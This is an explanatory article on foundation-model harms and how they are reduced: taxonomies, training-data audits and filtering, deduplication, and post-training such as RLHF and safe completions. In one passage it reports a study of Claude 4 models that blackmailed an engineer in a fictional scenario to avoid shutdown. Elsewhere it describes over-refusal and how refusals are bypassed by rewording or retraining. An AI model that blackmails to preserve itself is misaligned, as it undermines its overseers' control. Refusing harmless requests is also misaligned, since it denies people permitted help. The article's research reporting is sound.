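# Harms of Foundation Models and the Practices Used to Find and Reduce Them

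## Foundation models and the harms that pass into products built on them

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that one organisation trains on broad data and many others adapt to their own tasks. The best-known kind is the language model behind a chatbot; others produce images, video or computer code. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They rejected "language model" as too narrow and "general-purpose model" because it hides how unfinished such a model is before it is adapted. Weaknesses in a foundation model can pass into the products built on it. Much of the research has focused on three: models produce false statements, abusive text, and a skewed picture of people and the world.

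### From raw data to a product

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, divides the development of a model into six stages. The maker (the organisation that trains the model) usually carries out the first three. It first collects text, images and other material from across the internet. Its staff and contractors then clean this material, remove duplicates and filter out some kinds of harmful content.

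The model then goes through pretraining, in which it predicts hidden parts of billions or trillions of examples. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a sentence about liking some kind of sprouts, with the kind left blank. After a wrong prediction, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the right word becomes a little more likely. The text itself contains the answers, so nobody has to label it, and the dataset can therefore be very large. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, sometimes hundreds of thousands. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any manner present in its data, pleasant or not. In post-training, the maker shapes that behaviour, for instance by giving the model good answers to imitate, or by having people compare answers and rewarding the kind they prefer.

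A builder, who makes a product on top of the model, often carries out the remaining stages (integration, release and monitoring). For example, a state's public-benefits office might want an assistant to advise people claiming food aid or health coverage. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the office buys access to a model. It can adapt the model by training it a little further on the office's own examples, or by writing standing instructions that accompany every question. It can also ground the model by supplying the benefits rulebook and requiring answers to follow from it. The office then adds a chat window and perhaps a filter for abusive messages. Bengio and colleagues call the result a system, to distinguish it from the model inside it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface, web access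 and content processing. Finally, the office opens the assistant to the public and, if it is careful, monitors what the assistant does.

The example resembles real projects. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has announced that Maryland will use a Claude-powered assistant to help residents apply for several programmes, including Medicaid (public health coverage for people on low incomes) and SNAP (federal food aid). Code for America (2026), a nonprofit, is developing Claude-based tools for benefits caseworkers. Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026) describes one of these tools, which answers narrow policy questions using federal regulations, state manuals and official directives.

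### What is new about these harms

Governments were harming people with software well before foundation models. Arkansas used an algorithm to determine how much home care Medicaid would give a person. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) gives the account of Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued the state over it. Thousands of residents lost hours of care, and for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked, until De Liban figured it out alone. So neither opacity nor serious damage is new. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) accept that many of the harms they catalogue will look familiar from older technology.

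But the Arkansas algorithm had a single task. It used facts about a person to set an amount of care, which an outsider could compare with what the person needed. A foundation model has no single intended task, so its maker has no comparable standard to test it against. Bommasani and colleagues observe that it is easier to reason about the effects of a specific system on specific users than about the effects of a model that could be used in any number of unforeseen products. For example, a maker testing a model may not know that a benefits office will later have claimants use it.

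The training data is also too large for anyone to read. Earlier systems commonly learned from examples that people had labelled by hand, and the cost of labelling limited the size of those collections. In *Who is Responsible?*, a survey of work on responsible generative AI, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) report that current training sets contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and judge manual curation infeasible at that size. They add that the outputs are open-ended and that the models choose words partly at random. A tester therefore can't list every possible answer in advance, and the same question may get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. This makes a clean test result weaker evidence for a foundation model than for a program that calculates hours of care.

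Bommasani and colleagues reported that by 2021 almost all leading language systems were adaptations of a few foundation models, and they warned that every adapted model inherits the flaws of the one beneath it. "Inherits" is probably a little strong, because one builder's rulebook or filter may stop a fault that another builder's product lets through. Researchers have to measure how much gets through case by case. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues add that the shared model becomes invisible inside thousands of applications, which makes harm hard to trace to its origin. Improvements to the foundation model can also reach every product that uses it.

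### Fault, harm and risk

A fault is a defect in what a model or product does, such as a false answer about an income limit. Harm is the damage to a person or group that may follow, such as a family going without food aid it is legally entitled to. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

A fault in a model does not always cause harm, because a caseworker may catch the false answer in time. Harm can also occur without a fault in the model, as when a family loses out because the office forgot to update the manual that the model followed exactly. Risk also depends on whose losses one counts. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues imagine a company that discovers racial bias in its hiring software. The company may worry mainly about its reputation, while civil society worries about the applicants' rights.

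Allocative harms affect who gets things such as hours of care, jobs or food aid, while representational harms concern how a system depicts people. Microsoft's *Frontiers of multimodal learning* describes representational harms as depictions that cast some groups as inferior to others or less worthy of attention. Allocative harms often leave a record, such as a refused claim, but representational harms may not, and some are visible only across many outputs. For example, one picture of a male programmer is unremarkable, but the harm becomes visible when several hundred pictures of programmers include no women.

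### Factual error, toxicity and misrepresentation

A factual error is a false statement that a model presents as fact. People call it a hallucination when it is also plausible and confident. Models learn to produce likely text, which is not always true. For example, The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes 2024 tests in which New York City's chatbot for business owners suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy.

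Toxicity is rude, hateful, threatening or abusive content. Researchers usually score it with a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories such as acceptable and harmful. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues cite a study by Abid and colleagues in which prompts containing the word "Muslim" led a model to produce violent language. Such output also stereotypes Muslims, so a single sentence can be both toxic and a misrepresentation.

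Misrepresentation means data or outputs that leave out, stereotype or wrongly depict people or the world. The phrase "data misrepresentation" covers two things that are easily confused. One is a skew in the training data. Microsoft reports that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, recognised a baby's pacifier 92.9 percent of the time when a baby was in the picture and 30.8 percent when no baby was. CLIP had learned to rely on babies and pacifiers appearing together in its training data.

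The other is an output that passes a skew on to the user. When researchers asked DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, for photos of a computer programmer, human annotators saw no women in 500 generated images. Labour statistics record women in that job, so the images were more skewed than the actual workforce. A more explicit request does not always help, because prompts that named a place, such as one for a birthday party in Nigeria, could produce pictures of notably lower quality.

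### How published taxonomies divide the harms

There is no agreed list. Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue from a research institute, holds 26 taxonomies. The one by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues is among the widest. They coded 167 papers and recorded whether each harm fell on individuals, on society or on the biosphere, meaning ecosystems and the planet. Fourteen categories came out:

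- bias and societal prejudices
- misinformation, disinformation and propaganda
- unreliable performance
- cybersecurity
- privacy
- systemic social and economic harms
- legal and regulatory violations
- environmental effects
- misuse
- lock-in and opacity
- overdependence on the technology
- data risks
- value misalignment
- extreme or catastrophic risks

Bias appeared in 42.5 percent of the papers, misinformation in about 27 percent, unreliable performance in about 26 percent, and catastrophic risks in roughly 1 percent. These figures measure what academics writing in English had chosen to study by 2023, not how often each harm occurs.

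Factual error, toxicity and misrepresentation do not correspond exactly to these categories. Hallucinated information falls under misinformation, while inaccurate output falls under unreliable performance, as does toxic output. Toxic training data fall under data risks.

Bengio and colleagues sort risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They count fabricated information as a malfunction. Bias has no heading of its own because the 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a 2021 taxonomy in Ai2's catalogue, matches the three faults more closely. One of its six groups combines discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, and another covers misinformation.

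The choice of taxonomy matters because people tend to test for what is on their list. A benefits office that used the three groups of Bengio and colleagues as its checklist could launch a product without checking it for stereotypes. The office might do better with *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, also in the catalogue, which sorts harms by what happens to people. It covers representational and allocative harms, as well as harms to quality of service (the product works worse for some users than for others), personal relations and social systems.

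### Identify, measure, mitigate, monitor

Practitioners tend to work in a cycle, whatever list of harms they start from. Microsoft's *Identify potential harms*, a training unit for builders, breaks the first step into four tasks: list the harms that the product might cause, rank them by likelihood and impact, test whether they occur, and write down the results. The testing is usually red teaming, in which people deliberately probe the product for failures.

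Harms can be difficult to rank. The unit's example is a kitchen assistant that might give wrong cooking times, or a recipe for a lethal poison to someone who asks for one. The poison is worse, but undercooked chicken is likely to be far more common. Microsoft offers no formula for weighing the two and leaves the team to decide through discussion, with legal or policy experts if needed.

The next step is to measure how often a fault occurs and for whom. For representational harms, Microsoft advises a mix of methods, including searching for outputs already known to be objectionable, comparing accuracy between demographic groups, and changing one detail of a request to see how the output changes. Raza and colleagues found many benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) for bias and toxicity, but few for failures of whole systems in which a model uses other software tools.

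Mitigation is any change meant to make a harm rarer or milder, and it can have drawbacks. Adding the word "female" to a request for a portrait of an announcer mostly produced women, as intended, but the pictures became less varied and lower in quality. Monitoring continues after release because rules, users and models all change. Amanda Renteria, who heads Code for America, told Axios that states should try a system in small counties before going statewide, and should watch for sharp drops in eligibility as a sign that something has gone wrong. Any problems found are added to the list of harms, and the process is repeated.

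### How each fault could reach a claimant

Suppose the benefits office has launched its assistant, and a woman who works irregular shifts asks whether she still qualifies for food aid. SNAP and Medicaid are due to adopt stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027. Training data that predate the change will contain the old rules far more often than the new ones, so unless the office has grounded the model well, it may confidently state an old rule. If she then doesn't apply, or reports her income incorrectly, the false answer can lead to a harm of allocation, in which she loses aid she qualifies for. Axios reports that a slight mismatch in income between two applications can be enough to remove an eligible person from a programme, and that people wrongly denied benefits can go months without compensation.

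Toxicity could also cause harm in a less obvious way. Another claimant pastes in a threatening message from a former partner and asks whether moving out would affect the claim. The assistant might reply in the same threatening tone. That would injure the claimant, and it would also be a representational harm if the reply demeaned them as a member of some group. Post-training should make such replies uncommon. A more likely failure may be that the office's own filter scores the pasted message as abusive and blocks it, which would leave someone in danger without an answer.

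Misrepresentation would be the hardest of the three for the office to notice. Models perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data, so a claimant who writes in Haitian Creole may get a vaguer list of required documents than a neighbour who writes in English, and may lose the claim over a missing form. If much of the training text about welfare concerns fraud, the assistant may also add a fraud warning to its answer to an ordinary question about wages. Each answer looks harmless by itself, and the pattern would show only if somebody compared answers across groups of claimants.

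New York City's chatbot suggests how long a product can stay in use after its faults are known. The city launched it in 2023, and journalists published its false answers in 2024. It stayed online until a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 and discontinued it. Its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot* reports that it ran on Microsoft's Azure AI. A shop owner who got a wrong answer therefore could not tell whether the fault was in Microsoft's technology or in what the city had built with it.

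That uncertainty is one reason why people who work on these harms disagree about where effort does the most good. Some start with the training data, since a model can hardly pass on what it never learned. Others would train the model to behave well, using examples, preferences and written rules, so that every product built on it benefits. A third group expects any model to fail sometimes and relies on grounding, filters and human review around it. A fourth would start with the setting of use and the people affected, who may know of harms that no engineer has thought to test for and may conclude that the office should not deploy an assistant at all. Most practitioners combine the four approaches, consistent with what Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth, which means layering independent safeguards so that others still hold when one fails. They disagree about which layer deserves priority,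 what evidence would settle that, and whether the maker of the model or the builder of the product should answer for the result.

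## The case for fixing the training data

Advocates of fixing the training data argue that a maker can prevent harm most reliably before the model exists. Pretraining teaches a model to predict whatever its maker collected, including slurs and outdated rules, and every product built on the model draws on what it learned. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, compare a dataset to a root and the models trained on it to leaves, and prefer to treat the root. Later remedies also tend to leave the unwanted material in place. A maker can train a finished model to refuse certain requests, but Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that adversaries can get around this with a clever prompt or some further training.

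In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the best-known statement of this view, Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that a large dataset is not necessarily representative. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 survey found that 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Harassment makes the big sites unwelcoming to some groups, and the smaller forums where they write instead attract fewer links, so web crawlers are less likely to find them. Filters then remove still more of what these groups write. In their account, each step increases the share of dominant views in the data.

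Bender and colleagues also warn of "documentation debt", which builds up when nobody documents a dataset during collection and it grows too large to document afterwards. They recommend budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as that budget can cover. Makers have not followed this advice, given that they train on trillions of tokens. Washington (2025), in *Fragile Foundations*, revives the idea and recommends that makers structure and document their collections as a library does. Washington also warns that models may give outdated versions of the law, for example on unemployment.

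### What auditors found in the data

Much of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers search a public dataset for problems. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million English documents from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web. The largest source was Google's patent site, which includes machine-translated patents. About 51 percent of the pages were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted only 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States.

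Dodge and colleagues also looked for a link between the data and a model's behaviour. They took a model pretrained on C4 and asked it pairs of questions, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. Its answers favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab". In C4 itself, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7 percent near "Arab". This is a correlation, and they say they have not shown a cause. But the gap was smaller in C4's *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so choosing different sources might well change what a model learns.

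Image datasets looked worse. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe found pornography, depictions of rape and racist slurs in LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images (*Multimodal datasets*, 2021). Its successor, LAION-5B, contained thousands of images of child sexual abuse, according to an investigation described in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen had trained on parts of LAION-5B, and cleaning the dataset did not change those models.

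Enlarging a dataset does not necessarily dilute its harmful material. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech detector over millions of captions from LAION-400M and from a set of two billion. The share of captions that scored above a cutoff was nearly 12 percent higher in the larger set. It was still below 1 percent, but 0.7 percent of two billion is 14 million captions. Some of those may be merely political, because the detector is imprecise. It gave a partisan headline about immigration and taxes a hate score of 0.902 out of 1.

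### From a web crawl to a training set

Developers turn a raw web crawl into training data through a series of filters. Source selection comes first because it takes little compute. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) discarded pages from a list of 4.6 million web domains without reading them, and scored the remaining addresses by the words they contained. It then extracted the text of each page and dropped any page whose main language scored below 0.65 in the language identification software. C4 required a score of 0.99 for English, which probably excluded some pages that mix languages.

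The maker next removes repeated text, a step called deduplication, and may then apply a blocklist. C4's creators threw out every page that contained any of about 400 words, most related to sex. The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions. A blocklist is fast and easy to inspect, but it can't distinguish a pornographic page from one about sexual health.

Classifiers can take more context into account. Some estimate quality, such as the one OpenAI trained for GPT-3 to pick out pages resembling Wikipedia, books and the pages that Reddit users link to. Bender and colleagues object that nobody measured what else this filter removed. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024), a review of development tools, criticizes developers for applying one loose idea of "high quality" to every kind of text.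 Other classifiers estimate harm by scoring each passage for toxicity or sexual content.

Few makers seem to do all of this thoroughly. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes most pretraining as relying on simple filters that remove only a little harmful content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says that Beam's makers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, but left detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

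### Where to set the threshold

A classifier gives each page a score, and somebody has to decide which scores are too high. Suppose a crawl contains 10,000 pages, of which 100 are harmful. Three cutoffs might give the following results, using invented but plausible numbers.

| Remove pages scoring above | Harmful pages removed | Harmful pages missed | Harmless pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
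| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 1,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 30 more harmful pages but also removes 280 more harmless ones, or about nine for each harmful page. Lowering it further to 0.2 catches only 15 more harmful pages and removes another 1,200 harmless ones, or 80 for each. Researchers describe this tradeoff using recall, the share of harmful pages that the filter removes, and precision, the share of removed pages that are harmful. At 0.5, recall is 80 percent but precision is only 21 percent, because harmful pages are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless pages leads the filter to remove more harmless pages than harmful ones.

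In a dataset the size of C4, the middle setting would keep about 730,000 harmful pages and remove about 11 million harmless ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. A maker would presumably accept losing much more harmless data to exclude images of child abuse than to exclude swearing.

### Datasheets

Filtering involves many choices that go unrecorded, so people who hold this view want makers to write them down. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a document that accompanies a dataset and records details such as how its creators collected it, what it contains and what they intend it for. Dodge and colleagues adapted the idea to web-scale text, for which many of the usual questions, such as who wrote the text, have no answer. They ask makers to report where the pages came from, examine the text itself, and describe what the filters removed. That last step is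 easy to forget, and only someone who kept the discarded pages can do it.

A datasheet's warnings only work if users heed them. CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion images and captions, has a datasheet which warns that the dataset very probably contains sensitive data. Its curators meant it for academic research but released it under a licence that permits commercial use. People have downloaded it and its smaller versions more than two million times. Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool and found credit card and passport numbers in it. They estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés.

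### Filtering single tokens

Most filters keep or discard whole documents. Discarding a long, useful page because of one bad paragraph wastes good data, but if the page is kept, a model can still learn from that paragraph. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford therefore tried filtering individual tokens.

They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, since the models they could afford to train were too small to show dangerous abilities. They wanted a model with as little knowledge of medicine as possible that still had knowledge of biology. They first marked the medical tokens in a sample of text, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable topics. They then trained a small classifier to do the same across the whole training set. The classifier uses the words on both sides of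 a token, so it can distinguish a virus that infects patients from a computer virus. In one version of the method, the model still receives the medical tokens as input but is never trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder also replaces each of those tokens, so the model never receives them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (weights) and measured how well each predicted the text of medical articles. They then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict that text equally well. For the largest model trained with blanked-out tokens, the estimate was about one seven-thousandth of the computation that model had used. This "7,000-fold compute slowdown" applies only to learning medicine. The filtered model does not run more slowly, and its other abilities did not fall by anything close to that factor. Filtering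 whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size, which is encouraging because one might have expected larger models to learn more from whatever the filter missed.

The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model generated the claim that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Scores in other sciences and the humanities held up, though biology suffered slightly. The filtering was also fairly hard to undo. Restoring the medical ability by further training took about 13 times as many tokens as it did after a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. The 7,000-fold figure doesn't measure how hard an attacker would have to work, because an attacker who can retrain the model starts with everything else it has learned.

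This method may carry over only partly to the three faults. Rathi and Radford's classifier mislabeled about 11 percent of tokens, and the benefit shrank quickly when they added more errors on purpose. Lowering the threshold recovered some of the benefit in larger models but weakened everything else they learned. Medicine also has its own vocabulary, whereas toxic and stereotyped sentences mostly consist of ordinary words, so there may be no particular token to remove. Experiments that remove toxic text from the training data have had mixed results, partly because a model that has seen little abuse can be harder to train to handle it. The method looks best suited to removing a body of knowledge, but a benefits office that advises people on Medicaid would want its model to keep what it knows about medicine.

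### Memorisation and deduplication

A model sometimes stores a passage of its training data closely enough to repeat it. This matters when the passage is someone's address or a chapter of a novel. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the text is stored in the model's weights, from extraction, where somebody gets the model to output it. Researchers infer memorisation from extraction, and they normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches can happen by chance. Cooper and colleagues extracted the whole first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released for anyone to download.

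Looser standards for what counts as memorised produce higher figures. Cooper criticises another paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that retrained models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. It counted matches as short as five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and its prompts contained detailed summaries of the text. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could count as memorised. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, of several hundred words, are genuine. The distinction matters in practice because prospective plaintiffs had asked Cooper about using the paper in copyright lawsuits.

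Repetition in training data is a main cause of memorisation, because each repeat of a passage makes the model a little more likely to reproduce it. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites a finding that models generate a passage seen ten times about 1,000 times more often than one seen once. Web text is also full of repetition. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in C4, a dataset of web text whose creators had already tried to remove duplicates.

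Lee and colleagues used two methods, the first of which finds exact copies. It joins the whole dataset into one long string and sorts every ending of that string alphabetically. For example, the endings of "banana" sort into "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", so the repeated "ana" appears at the start of two neighbouring entries. In a real dataset, a program scans the sorted list for neighbours that share their first 50 tokens.

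The second method finds near-copies, such as travel advertisements that differ only in the name of the city. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and estimates the similarity *s* of two documents, which is the number of runs found in both divided by the number found in either. Comparing every pair in full would take too long, so the method compares short numerical fingerprints of the documents and selects a pair for closer checking with probability 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰. This probability rises sharply with similarity, from about 0.04 percent at 0.5 to 30 percent at 0.7 and over 99 percent at 0.8.

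When a model was trained on data that had not been deduplicated, more than 1 percent of the tokens it produced unprompted belonged to passages copied from that data. After deduplication, the rate was about a tenth of that, and the model predicted new text just as well. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that deduplication helped with passages repeated up to about 100 times but not with those repeated more often, probably because it missed copies that differed enough from one another. Deduplication also doesn't protect a passport number that appears only once, so personal data needs a separate filter.

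### Whose text the filters remove

The most serious objection is that cleaning the data can itself misrepresent people. Dodge and colleagues examined what C4's blocklist had removed. Using software that guesses dialect, they estimated that the list had removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. Only about 31 percent of the removed pages they sampled fell into largely sexual groups, and others concerned medicine or law. They also read a small sample of removed pages and found that 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. These included discussions of same-sex marriage.

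Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters over sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a blocklist of sexual terms accounted for 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the flagged ones. That figure probably overstates how often the filters are wrong, because the sample was deliberately weighted toward sentences on which automated systems disagreed.

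Supporters of data work can reply that this is an argument against blocklists, and one they have made themselves. Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists on web text at all. In the 2026 audit, the same blocklist flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences about Central Americans, while two classifiers flagged 8.1 and 0.4 percent. But classifiers also have biases. Birhane and colleagues cite work in which detectors trained on standard abuse datasets judged tweets in African American English abusive at a substantially higher rate. Bender and colleagues would go further and have makers choose what to include, such as oral histories from people who write little online. That seems better, but it is slow, and nobody has shown that it can supply trillions of tokens.

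### What gets through

No filter catches everything at this scale. CommonPool's curators ran software to blur every face, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million. LAION filtered its data by image content, which let hateful captions through. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues accept that filtering is effective against some unwanted abilities, but add that it is costly and that whether a text is harmful often depends on its context.

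Even a perfect filter might not be enough. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators still produced unsafe pictures when their training data contained no unsafe images. With real images in the training set, the rate was 23.1 percent. The likely explanation is that a model can combine harmless things it has learned, such as a person and a knife, into something harmful. Further training on only safe images then raised the unsafe rate in every condition. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found a similar problem with text models, which may use a dangerous fact they never learned if a user pastes it into the conversation.

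The usual reply is that a partial reduction is still worth having, especially since *No Safe Dose* found that filtering caused almost no loss of image quality. Rathi and Radford also recommend data filtering as one safeguard among several. This argument is reasonable for toxicity and dangerous knowledge, but filtering does less to reduce factual error. A page that states last year's income limit for food aid was correct when it was written, and no toxicity or quality score will identify it as outdated.

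### What a builder can do about it

A more basic difficulty for the benefits office is that it rarely gets to see the data. Makers of commercial models seldom publish their training sets, and people disagree about whether they should have to. The audits above were possible because C4, LAION and CommonPool are public, and outsiders can't repeat them on a closed dataset.

The office does control the examples it uses to adapt the model and the manuals it supplies for grounding. Longpre and colleagues advise developers to read samples by hand, prefer well-documented datasets, and check a catalogue's claims about licences against the original source. An office with a few thousand past enquiries could do all of this in a week or two. It might find that hardly any came from Haitian Creole speakers, and collect more before launch. But if the model learned an old rule or a stereotype in pretraining,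 the office can't remove the pages responsible and retrain it. It has to rely on whatever the maker did to the model afterwards, or on its own safeguards.

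## The case for training the model to behave well

A maker that has filtered its data as well as it can still ends up with a model that has learned some slurs, stereotypes and outdated rules. People who put post-training first conclude that the model itself has to learn how to act. They also point to the reach of such training. The maker does it once, and every product built on the model starts from the result. A benefits office could hardly afford to collect and grade tens of thousands of example conversations, but it gets the benefit of that work when it buys access to the model. (A builder who retrains the model can weaken what the maker taught, but an office that only adds instructions and a rulebook leaves the weights alone.)

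Research at Anthropic suggests that a model can behave badly in situations its safety training didn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They mainly blame a gap in the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in the scenario the model worked on its own with software tools. They think the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would, which it had probably learned from science fiction during pretraining. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in a related scenario when the text named the AI Claude than when it used another name.

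### Imitation and human preferences

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns by imitation. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains a pretrained model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text now consists of questions followed by good answers. For a question about food aid, a good answer might include the rule, its source and a question about who else lives in the household.

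Good answers are expensive to write, and training by imitation doesn't show the model which of its own answers are bad. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train the model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) describes the version that became standard.

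People first read a question *x* with two answers and choose the better one. The maker then trains a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer answer *a* to answer *b*:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

If people did choose *a*, the preference loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

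loss = −ln σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*))

Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss small. For example, if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the other, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so training corrects the scores much more strongly. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 5 has no meaning by itself.

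In the last stage, the language model answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The maker subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the quantity to maximise is the average of:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) )

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to question *x*, π₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times more likely loses 0.3 points. The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, so without the penalty the language model may drift towards strange text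 that scores highly but that no person would choose. The penalty helps little when the raters prefer the wrong answer.

### Training against written principles

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and they don't record why one answer was better. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried to address both problems in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a list of principles and had a model criticise and revise its own answers in light of them. They also used a model instead of people to compare answers for harmlessness.

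Leading developers still use the ideas of 2022, but as parts of longer procedures. OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models with deliberative alignment, a method summarised in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). A model receives a prompt together with the relevant safety policy, reasons about the policy and answers. A second model, which also has the policy, discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains a new model on the remaining reasoning and answers without the policy in the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall it. Finally, OpenAI trains the model further with reinforcement learning.

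Anthropic uses a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and character the company wants its models to have and names several Claude models among the contributors. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, put its length at 20,000 words and discuss its use in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Askell and colleagues concede that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

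One reason to write so much down is that examples alone can be ambiguous. A model trained on examples of an assistant declining to guess someone's immigration status might learn to protect privacy, or merely to avoid the subject of immigration. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a written explanation resolves this ambiguity. Before the usual fine-tuning, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents that discussed a specification of how the model should behave. Models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed.

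### From refusals to safe completions

Until recently, safety training mostly taught models when to refuse. To show how badly this can work, Yuan and colleagues asked o3 in two ways for the same electrical details of igniting a small pyrotechnic charge. One request read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other began by asking how to light the charge at a distance, and o3 refused. The wording changed the intent o3 inferred, but the information would have been equally dangerous either way.

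The same habit leads models to refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. *XSTest* (2023), a test suite by Röttger and colleagues, checks for it with questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. If training rewards only the avoidance of harm, refusing always earns the full reward, so the model does well by refusing anything that looks like a bad request. OpenAI's earlier policy encouraged this by calling for a refusal whenever a prompt too closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. A benefits assistant trained that way might decline to tell a worried claimant what counts as fraud.

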